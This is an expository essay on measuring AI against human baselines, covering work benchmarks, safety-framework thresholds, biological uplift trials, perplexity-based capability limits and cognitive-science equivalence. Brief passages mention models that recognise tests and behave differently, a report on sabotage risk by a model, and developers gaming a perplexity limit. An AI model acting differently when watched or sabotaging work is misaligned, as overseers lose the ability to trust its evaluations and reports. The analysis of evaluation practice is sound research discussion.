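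*GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, covers more conventional office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations, including nursing, law and engineering. A typical task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts from the same occupation compare two responses to the task, without being told which is the AI system's, and choose the better one or call a tie. The headline score is the percentage of comparisons that the system wins or ties.

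Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original study, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Because ties count in the system's favour, parity is slightly above 50%. If 10% of comparisons were ties and the system and the professionals each won half of the rest, the system would score 55%. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict only about 71% of the time.

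The Remote Labor Index and GDPval give more direct evidence than a time horizon that a system can do the work, because the judges look at the kind of product a client would receive. The Remote Labor Index provides the stronger evidence for freelance work, since clients had paid for the projects. However, it excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and GDPval's original tasks gave the system all the relevant information at the start. So neither score shows that a system can hold down a job in which it has to find out what is needed, remember earlier decisions and deal with colleagues.

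An average can also hide rare but serious mistakes. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 lost, they classified about 3% of its failures as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice that could cause physical harm. A hospital might reject a system because of such errors even if it usually wrote better reports than the staff.

Both comparisons set the model's work against a single piece of work by one professional. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably fail to match the first on some projects, so a typical freelancer would score below 100% on the Remote Labor Index. Evaluators could measure that score by giving the projects to more freelancers and having the same judges assess the results. Without it, readers can't compare how often Fable 5.2 equalled one successful professional with how often another person would have done so.

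### Counting actions instead of hours

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players have to discover both the rules and the goal, the human number is a count of actions. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, it scored each level as follows:

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{AI}}}\right)^2$$

Here $a_{\text{human}}$ is the human baseline for the level and $a_{\text{AI}}$ is the number of actions the system takes. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels of a game count for more than early ones, and the final result is the average over all games.

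Because the ratio is squared, the total is easy to misinterpret. A score of 25% could come from a system that learned all the games slowly, finishing every level with twice as many actions as people, or from one that matched people on a few levels and failed the rest. At launch, all the leading models scored below 1%, while people could finish all the games. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so those scores are a poor guide to current systems.

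ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a player takes in the game. A system may use any amount of computation to choose its next move, just as METR ignores how long a system runs. This suits a test of how much a player learns from each attempt, an ability that matters in work where attempts are expensive, such as laboratory experiments. But the games are not work that employers need done, and evaluators have yet to show that the scores predict success in a job. The scores therefore provide evidence about learning in unfamiliar settings, but very little evidence about whether a system can do professional work.

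### People and AI working together

All these tests compare an AI system working alone with people who, in most cases, also work alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that such comparisons lead developers to build replacements for workers. They want evaluators to ask how much more a person can achieve with the system. They say that tests of solo performance mostly reward confident answers and neglect abilities a good colleague needs, such as asking useful questions and admitting uncertainty.

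Their economic argument is that technologies which complement people's skills tend to raise productivity and wages, while those which replace workers can lower wages and increase inequality. It is hard to know how much benchmarks contribute to this. Companies would have strong financial reasons to automate work even if every benchmark measured teams of people and AI, but developers seem to improve what they can measure.

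A simpler reason to test people and AI together is that their solo scores don't reliably predict how well they will do as a team. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate system could make a team less effective, because people found its errors harder to predict. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks in their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now far out of date, but testing AI systems alone could not have revealed the slowdown.

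Checking the system's work takes time too. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what would happen if a professional gave each GDPval task to a model, reviewed the result and redid the task whenever it was not good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1 - w)H$$

Here $T$ is the expected time per task, $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ is the time needed for the review, $w$ is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and $H$ is the time the professional would need alone. Professionals took 404 minutes on average and needed about 109 minutes to review a result. GPT-5 took about five minutes and did well enough on 38.8% of tasks:

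$$5 + 109 + 0.612 \times 404 \approx 361 \text{ minutes}$$

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but using it this way would have saved them only about 11% of their time. If its success rate were 70.9% and the other numbers stayed the same, the saving would be about 43%. At a success rate below about 28%, using the model would take them longer than working without it. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure and can reuse nothing from failed work, so the real savings could be larger or smaller.

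METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared participants randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study was a pilot with a single task. Because nobody worked without AI, it measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the total benefit of using AI.

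Such studies are slow and expensive, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest using cheap solo tests to screen systems, simulated users to refine them, and real participants mainly for systems close to release. They would also keep solo tests for systems that have to work without help, such as driverless cars. This division seems right, because an employer deciding whether to give staff an assistant needs a different experiment from one deciding whether to leave the assistant in charge overnight.

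Some evaluators already test people and AI together when they study misuse, for example to find out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Kulveit and colleagues consider this good practice and warn that testing the AI system alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

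## Human-level triggers in safety frameworks

In their safety frameworks, AI developers often decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by comparing it with people, for example by whether it could replace a team of researchers. But the best trigger may be well below the human level or above it.

### The costs of a false alarm and a miss

Developers have to decide on safeguards before anyone knows for certain whether a model is dangerous, and they can make two mistakes. They can add safeguards to a harmless model, at a cost $F$, for instance because the model then refuses legitimate questions from biologists. Or they can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, at a cost $M$. If the probability that the model is dangerous is $p$, the expected cost of a false alarm is $(1-p)F$ and the expected cost of a miss is $pM$. Developers should therefore add the safeguards when:

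$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

The threshold for acting should be a 10% probability of danger if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

The human score matters only as evidence about $p$, since it doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose evaluators estimate that a model with half the experts' score has a 10% chance of giving dangerous help, and a model that equals the experts has a 40% chance. The trigger belongs at half the experts' score if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and somewhere above the experts' score if the two are equally bad.

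An expert score is usually better for ruling danger out than for establishing it. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that 95% of the dangerous ones and half of the harmless ones beat the experts on some test. A model that scores below the experts then has only about a 2% chance of being dangerous, while a model that beats them has about a 32% chance. If the developer adds safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 10%, it can leave them off the first model but should add them to the second, even though the second is probably harmless.

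A low score is reassuring only if it reflects what the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although it thought the effect was probably small. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Setting the trigger some way below the dangerous level leaves a margin for both problems.

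### Triggers based on research staff

Developers worry that models able to do AI research could speed up their own improvement, so that new dangers appear faster than anyone can prepare for them. Three companies describe this level of capability by comparison with their own staff or with the past pace of research.

| Framework | Comparison with staff | Comparison with past progress |
|---|---|---|
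| Anthropic, July 2026 | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier pace, partly because of automation |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As helpful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A research agent better than human scientists | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
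| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Could replace any Google team working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

If a framework has entries in both columns, meeting either comparison is enough to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind treats its two comparisons as separate "critical capability levels".

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. A model that could do all of a research team's work at three times the team's cost would satisfy Anthropic's condition on cost but probably not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires a model to help researchers rather than replace them, so a model could cross it without being able to finish a project alone. Of the thresholds that compare models to staff, this one will probably be met first. It is also hard to check, because few companies have given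 every researcher a mid-career engineer and measured the result.

Anthropic's comparison with past progress is the most detailed. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic defines a doubled pace as making two years' normal progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of nine per year from more computing power and better algorithms combined, doubling the pace would mean a factor of 81:

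$$9^2 = 81$$

The baseline is the fastest progress the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It is therefore a kind of human parameter value: the speed at which people improve AI largely by themselves. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double that speed, because progress also depends on things like the supply of chips.

The July 2026 revision settled how to treat a case in which progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace, but AI tools restored the earlier pace. The tools have then doubled the speed of research, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because progress might continue at this steady pace instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and the rule is reasonable for that purpose. But a company in this position would already depend on AI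 for half its progress, and might want closer checks on that work even if the overall pace had not changed.

Anthropic earlier used a much more junior employee as its comparison. Under the *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, as archived in ETO AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies, a model would cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an "entry-level remote-only Researcher" at the company or dramatically accelerate AI development. In March 2025 the company split these two criteria into separate thresholds with different requirements.

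A model that could do a new recruit's job but not a senior scientist's would have crossed the earlier threshold without meeting today's staff comparison. The change can look as if Anthropic raised the bar as its models approached it. In the company's defence, replacing one junior researcher isn't dangerous in itself, and the current wording is closer to the harm it wants to prevent. But the older trigger gave more time to prepare, which is valuable if failing to spot a dangerous capability could cause serious harm. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements.

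Anthropic's obligations after crossing the threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now commits to delaying only in certain situations, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

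Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped and others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In the formula, $M$ is smaller when rivals are about to release equally dangerous models, because a pause then prevents less harm, so pausing makes sense only at a higher probability. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody pauses. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says that outside bodies would probably have to judge each developer's safety case.

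### Expert scores and novices in biology

In biology, developers have compared models with experts mainly to find out whether a model might help someone make a weapon. The best-known example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions from April 2025. Virologists with internet access answered questions matched to their specialities and got 22.1% right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% overall, and it beat 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on the questions that person had answered. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the experts' average.

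Developers soon switched on stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was over its threshold, but it had not concluded that it was. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July, saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both decisions make sense if missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm, but they would have been premature under a rule that required danger to be more likely than not.

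A model that beats experts on a quiz may still be of little use to a novice. o3 answered about 44% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, and a novice often can't tell which answers are wrong. At that rate, someone who had to solve five such problems with no second attempts would succeed less than 2% of the time. Real projects allow second attempts, but they also require manual skill, equipment and the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Experts have these, but a written answer supplies few of them. It is also possible that a model that scores below experts gives a beginner the most useful help, by explaining basic techniques clearly.

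The thresholds are mostly about people who use the model. One of Anthropic's biological thresholds concerns significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Another concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic decides whether the team would otherwise have needed the specialist by imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly compares novices who use its model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, evaluators could compare each model with people using the previous one, and every model could then add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold.

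Evaluators need to test people to measure such help directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. Evaluators do not need an expert score, though one may help them judge how serious the difference is.

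Studies of this kind have produced very different results depending on the task novices were given. When Anthropic tested Opus 4, participants spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. In a 2026 study of biology questions and other computer-based tasks, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

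The results in a real laboratory were much less dramatic. In summer 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless tasks that represented parts of a virology project. Of those with AI, 5.2% (roughly four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (roughly five people) of those without it.

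So few people finished in either group that this result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026, and researchers would have to repeat the trial with those models to measure their effect.

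### Why Anthropic moved from fixed tests to argued cases

An expert baseline becomes less informative as models improve. In the example with a 20% prior probability of danger, half of the harmless models beat the experts. Suppose models improve until 95% of the harmless ones beat the experts, the same share as among the dangerous ones. A model that beats the experts then has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. Evaluators could write harder questions, but it becomes difficult to find people who can answer them and provide a new human score.

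In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its automated tests of research ability, so the tests could no longer rule out the entry-level researcher threshold. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

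Anthropic had begun to give up fixed tests earlier. Its 2023 policy included a test of whether models could survive and copy themselves without human help, and passing it would have led automatically to stronger safeguards. By October 2024, when it revised the policy, Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally specified did not justify those safeguards and that a model with those abilities should only prompt further evaluation. The revised policy stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

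The reports published under the current policy are built around such arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 report makes numbered claims about the risk of misaligned models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that existing protections would probably prevent the worst harm. Evaluation scores are only part of the support for these claims, which can also draw on evidence about training, monitoring and earlier models. A reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it.

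The disadvantage of an argued case is that nobody can say beforehand exactly which result would change the company's conclusion. An outsider can check whether a score crossed the line on a fixed test, but two competent reviewers can read the same evidence in an argued case and disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

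Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold, in a stock-market filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company cited what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not base the decision on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem to have met the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain.

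As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Acting on a forecast is sensible when protections take months to build. But little of this decision rested on measuring a model against people. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold without claiming that any existing model could replace its researchers.

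Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone. Developers could keep cheap tests with low pass thresholds as alarms, and use argued cases to decide what to do when an alarm goes off. Google DeepMind similarly sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to give itself time to respond. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

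### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman used the human reference differently, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman added that the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

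Such a limit needs a scale on which both people and AI systems have a position. OpenAI's candidate is *perplexity*, which its chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare how well their models predict. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed:

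$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position $i$. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

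Perplexity has advantages for this purpose. It changes smoothly, and it still distinguishes between models that have all reached the top of a benchmark. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

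However, perplexity is badly suited to a limit defined relative to people. In a study first posted in 2022, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues asked people to predict the next token in passages from the web. In the first experiment, people's first guess was right about 30% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 49% of the time. In the second, participants chose between two possible tokens and said how confident they were, and the researchers used their answers to estimate human perplexity. People did worse than even small language models in both experiments.

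The participants had little practice, and more training would have helped them somewhat. The estimate of human perplexity is also rough, because people aren't used to stating precise probabilities. But the small models were far less capable than GPT-3.5, the earliest model in OpenAI's figures. Nobody seems to have measured how well people predict OpenAI's code, though it would be surprising if they did better than any of these 13 models. AI systems therefore probably passed the human value on this scale before the proposal's starting point, while they were still worse than people at almost all professional work.

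A rule that AI may exceed human performance by no more than a set amount would mean very little if developers measured the gap in perplexity. A model from 2022 already outperformed people on this measure without threatening human control of the future. People don't need to predict the exact next word to write a program or run a company, so their score on this task is a poor guide to their abilities. Developers could still agree on a fixed limit, such as training no model with a lower perplexity than the best one of 2026. That might slow progress, but the limit would be set relative to existing AI rather than to people.

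OpenAI could try to connect the scale to people indirectly, by finding the perplexity at which models begin to match human researchers. But this point isn't fixed, because perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving feedback. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

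Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect from freely downloadable models. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, capping perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would apply to those models, especially since a cap would encourage companies to put more effort into the other methods.

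Anthropic's chief science officer made a similar objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but objects that a limit based on loss would take no account of reinforcement learning. Lorica adds that, in Anthropic's view, such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite its own alignment problems. The limit could therefore promote a riskier kind of training.

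Pachocki had anticipated some of these difficulties. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he listed four: comparisons between companies are hard, perplexity isn't tied to any ability that would call for action, it doesn't account for later training, and nobody knows how low it can go. There is a minimum because some unpredictability in text is unavoidable.

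Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the measure. They give the absurd example of an extremely capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler versions would be harder to find. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it was relaxed.

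Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because they think a flawed limit that companies could improve is better than none. This is a fair argument for using perplexity as one of several limits, and Pachocki wants to combine it with other measurements. But the argument doesn't justify using perplexity to compare models with people, so that comparison would have to rely entirely on the other measurements.

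Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control, but relative ability is only loosely related to control, and better measurement wouldn't change that. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for about two decades, and people have not lost control of them. A model that is worse than people at most things could still do serious damage if it ran unsupervised on important computers. A more useful human measurement for this purpose would be whether people, perhaps with tools, can still detect and correct a system's mistakes.

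To make that measurement, developers would have to define "people". If the limit rises as people become more capable by using AI, each new model could raise the limit for the next. A baseline of unaided people would avoid this circularity but ignore the tools that supervisors would have. Developers could instead set the baseline as people with the tools available in a fixed year, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their biological thresholds.

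### Human ability in legal definitions

Legislators have used similar comparisons. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Act defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that might escape human control.

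The second characteristic has the same gaps as the company frameworks, and they matter more in a law. The bill does not specify whether a system has to match an average adult or a specialist in each domain, and the difference could be several years of progress. It also does not specify how to count domains, so a company could divide manual work into hundreds of tasks that its software can't do, and then argue that the system falls short in most domains. A system can satisfy this part of the definition just by matching people, so it could legally count as superintelligent without being better than people at anything.

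California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses a narrower comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon of mass destruction, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Including the harm in the definition is an improvement, because expertise alone does not make a model dangerous. But the "expert-level" requirement may exclude a model that gives a novice simple but effective help.

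Lawmakers have generally avoided making human ability the only test of which models a law covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, which a developer can calculate before training begins. The European Union's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Computing power is a crude indicator of danger, and a compute threshold will miss small models that become capable through better training. But lawyers will usually find it easier to agree on whether a model has crossed that threshold than on whether it thinks as well as a person in most domains.

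## How different mechanisms produce the same number

The claim that a system works the way people do describes its mechanism as well as its results. A score that matches the human value is weak evidence for that claim, because very different mechanisms can produce the same number.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Suppose two pupils work out 25 × 16 and both answer 400. One used long multiplication. The other doubled 25 and halved 16 to get 50 × 8, then did the same again to get 100 × 4. If the pupils give the same answer to every multiplication, they are *weakly equivalent*. To be *strongly equivalent*, they would also have to use the same procedure.

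The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew this distinction in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn developed it in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Both regarded thinking as a kind of computation and wanted psychology to describe the steps people go through. A program that only reproduced people's answers might help forecast them, but it wouldn't explain how people reach them.

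Passing a threshold is at most evidence of weak equivalence, and only for the questions on the test. A pupil who has only memorised the multiplication tables up to 12 will match one who can multiply any two numbers on every question in those tables, but not on 13 × 14. An evaluator who tests a system on 100 seven-digit lists has covered 0.001% of the ten million possible lists.

Most thresholds don't even test for weak equivalence, because they compare only total scores. If a person and a system each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they may have missed entirely different questions, and would then differ on 40 of the 100.

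### What counts as the same mechanism

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a researcher can describe an information-processing system. Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next.

| Level | What the researcher describes | Example of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the system solves, and why | A child and a calculator both multiply |
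| Algorithmic | How it represents information and what steps it takes | Two children both use long multiplication |
| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Two calculators have the same circuits |

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same thing, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Neither kind of equivalence requires the same physical parts, so a person and a computer could in principle be strongly equivalent.

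Even at the algorithmic level, whether two systems follow the same procedure depends on how finely one divides the steps. Two children doing long multiplication may get 6 × 7 differently, one by remembering it and the other by adding six sevens. They follow the same procedure only if getting 6 × 7 counts as a single step. To resolve this, Pylyshyn required a model of the mind to use the same basic operations as people, which he called the mind's *functional architecture*. This makes strong equivalence more precise, but psychologists then have to discover what people's basic operations are.

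Demanding a match in every detail would make the idea useless. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener joked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one (cited in Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*). The right level of detail depends on what needs explaining. To understand why a child makes mistakes when carrying digits, a teacher needs to know the steps the child takes, but not the chemistry of the child's neurons.

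### Sternberg's memory search

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) describes one of the best-known attempts to infer a mental procedure from a number. Eight students saw a list of one to six digits, one at a time. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, they saw a test digit and pulled one lever if it had been in the list and another if it hadn't. They chose the wrong lever only 1.3% of the time, so Sternberg could focus on their speed.

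Response times rose in an almost perfectly straight line:

$$T \approx 397 + 38k \text{ milliseconds}$$

Here $k$ is the number of digits in the list. In another experiment, six students kept the same one, two or four digits in mind for 180 trials at a time, including practice. The slope was again about 38 milliseconds per digit, so the extra practice with each list hadn't made the search faster.

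Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds per comparison. The other 400 milliseconds or so would cover everything that doesn't depend on the length of the list, such as recognising the test digit and moving the lever.

He also concluded that people check the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at the match, they would make $(k+1)/2$ comparisons on average when the digit was in the list and $k$ when it wasn't. The slope for "yes" answers would then be half the slope for "no" answers, but the two were nearly equal.

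Response times could rise with the length of the list even if people compared all the digits at once, because they would have to wait for the slowest comparison, and the slowest of many usually takes longer than the slowest of a few. Sternberg calculated the largest increase this could cause if each comparison took as long as it would have taken alone, and the measured increase was larger.

### A parallel search with the same slope

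That calculation doesn't rule out a parallel search in which the comparisons slow one another down. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, reviews such models, which he and others had developed by the early 1970s. They work rather like an internet connection with a fixed speed, where six files take the same total time to download whether they arrive one after another or all at once.

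Suppose a person can complete memory comparisons at a total rate of $u$ per millisecond. In a serial search, each comparison uses the full capacity and takes $1/u$ milliseconds on average, so searching a list of $k$ digits takes $k/u$ milliseconds.

In a parallel search, $k$ comparisons begin together and share the capacity equally, so each has a rate of $u/k$. Assume that the chance of a comparison finishing in the next instant depends only on its current rate, and not on how long it has been running. The rate at which any of the comparisons finishes is then:

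$$k \times \frac{u}{k} = u$$

The average wait for the first to finish is therefore $1/u$. The remaining $k-1$ comparisons now share the capacity, each at a rate of $u/(k-1)$. Their combined rate is again $u$, so the next one also takes $1/u$ on average, and so on until the search is complete:

$$E[T] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{u} + \frac{1}{u} + \dots + \frac{1}{u}}_{k \text{ times}} = \frac{k}{u}$$

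This is the same as for the serial search. With $u = 1/38$, or about 26 comparisons per second, the average search times in milliseconds are:

| Digits in the list | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, no slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| 4 | 152 | 152 | 79 |
| 6 | 228 | 228 | 93 |

The last column shows the kind of search Sternberg ruled out. The slope doesn't distinguish the other two. If the serial comparison times vary in the same way as the waits in the parallel search, the two searches also have the same spread of total times, so more trials of the same experiment wouldn't distinguish them.

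According to Townsend, a rising straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. A flat line would be more informative about the order of the comparisons. It would be strong evidence for a parallel search, because a serial search could produce it only by speeding up in exact proportion to the length of the list.

Psychologists have often concluded anyway that the search is serial. Townsend criticises researchers who mention the problem but then call the search serial because that seems simpler. He warns that such a convention soon becomes accepted as fact. Baylor University's teaching page *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory* still states that Sternberg found short-term memory to be searched serially.

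### Tests that separate the two searches

Townsend recommends experiments that slow down individual comparisons. Suppose a list has two items, each comparison takes 100 milliseconds, and an experimenter can add 30 milliseconds to either one, perhaps by making the item sound more like the test item. In a serial search, slowing both adds 60 milliseconds to the total. In a parallel search, slowing one raises the total from 100 to 130 milliseconds, and slowing the other as well adds nothing, because both comparisons finish at 130.

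This test assumes that slowing one comparison doesn't affect the other. It wouldn't identify the parallel search derived above, in which a finished comparison frees its capacity for the rest. The two delays would add up there as they do in a serial search, much as enlarging two files adds the download time of all the extra data to the total. Townsend accepts that every method requires assumptions and advises using more than one. More than 20 years later, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart".

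People may not all use the same mechanism. When researchers used a refined version of this test on memory search with five people, one showed a serial pattern throughout and another showed a parallel pattern throughout. The other three switched from serial to parallel when the delay before the test item rose from 0.7 to 2 seconds. Averaging the results would have suggested that all five searched serially. Five people are too few to show how common each pattern is, but an evaluator testing whether an AI system searches its memory "like a human" may have to specify which person's pattern to compare it with, and at what delay.

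### Anderson's general argument

Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that the same difficulty affects theories of mental representation in general. Psychologists agreed that people can picture things in their minds, but disagreed about whether people store the information as something like a picture or as abstract statements about what the picture would show.

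Anderson objected that a representation affects behaviour only through the processes that use it. Behavioural evidence therefore tests a representation and a process together, and a theorist who changes one can often keep the same predictions by changing the other.

Take a chess position. One program stores it as an image, and another as a list of statements such as "the white knight is on f3". Suppose that a function $f$ translates each image into its own list, and that $f^{-1}$ translates the list back. For any process $P$ that works on images, one can then build a process $P'$ that works on lists:

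$$P' = f \circ P \circ f^{-1}$$

Read from right to left, $P'$ turns the list into an image, does what the image program would do, and turns the result back into a list. Both programs give the same answers, so a person who sees only the answers can't tell which one stores an image.

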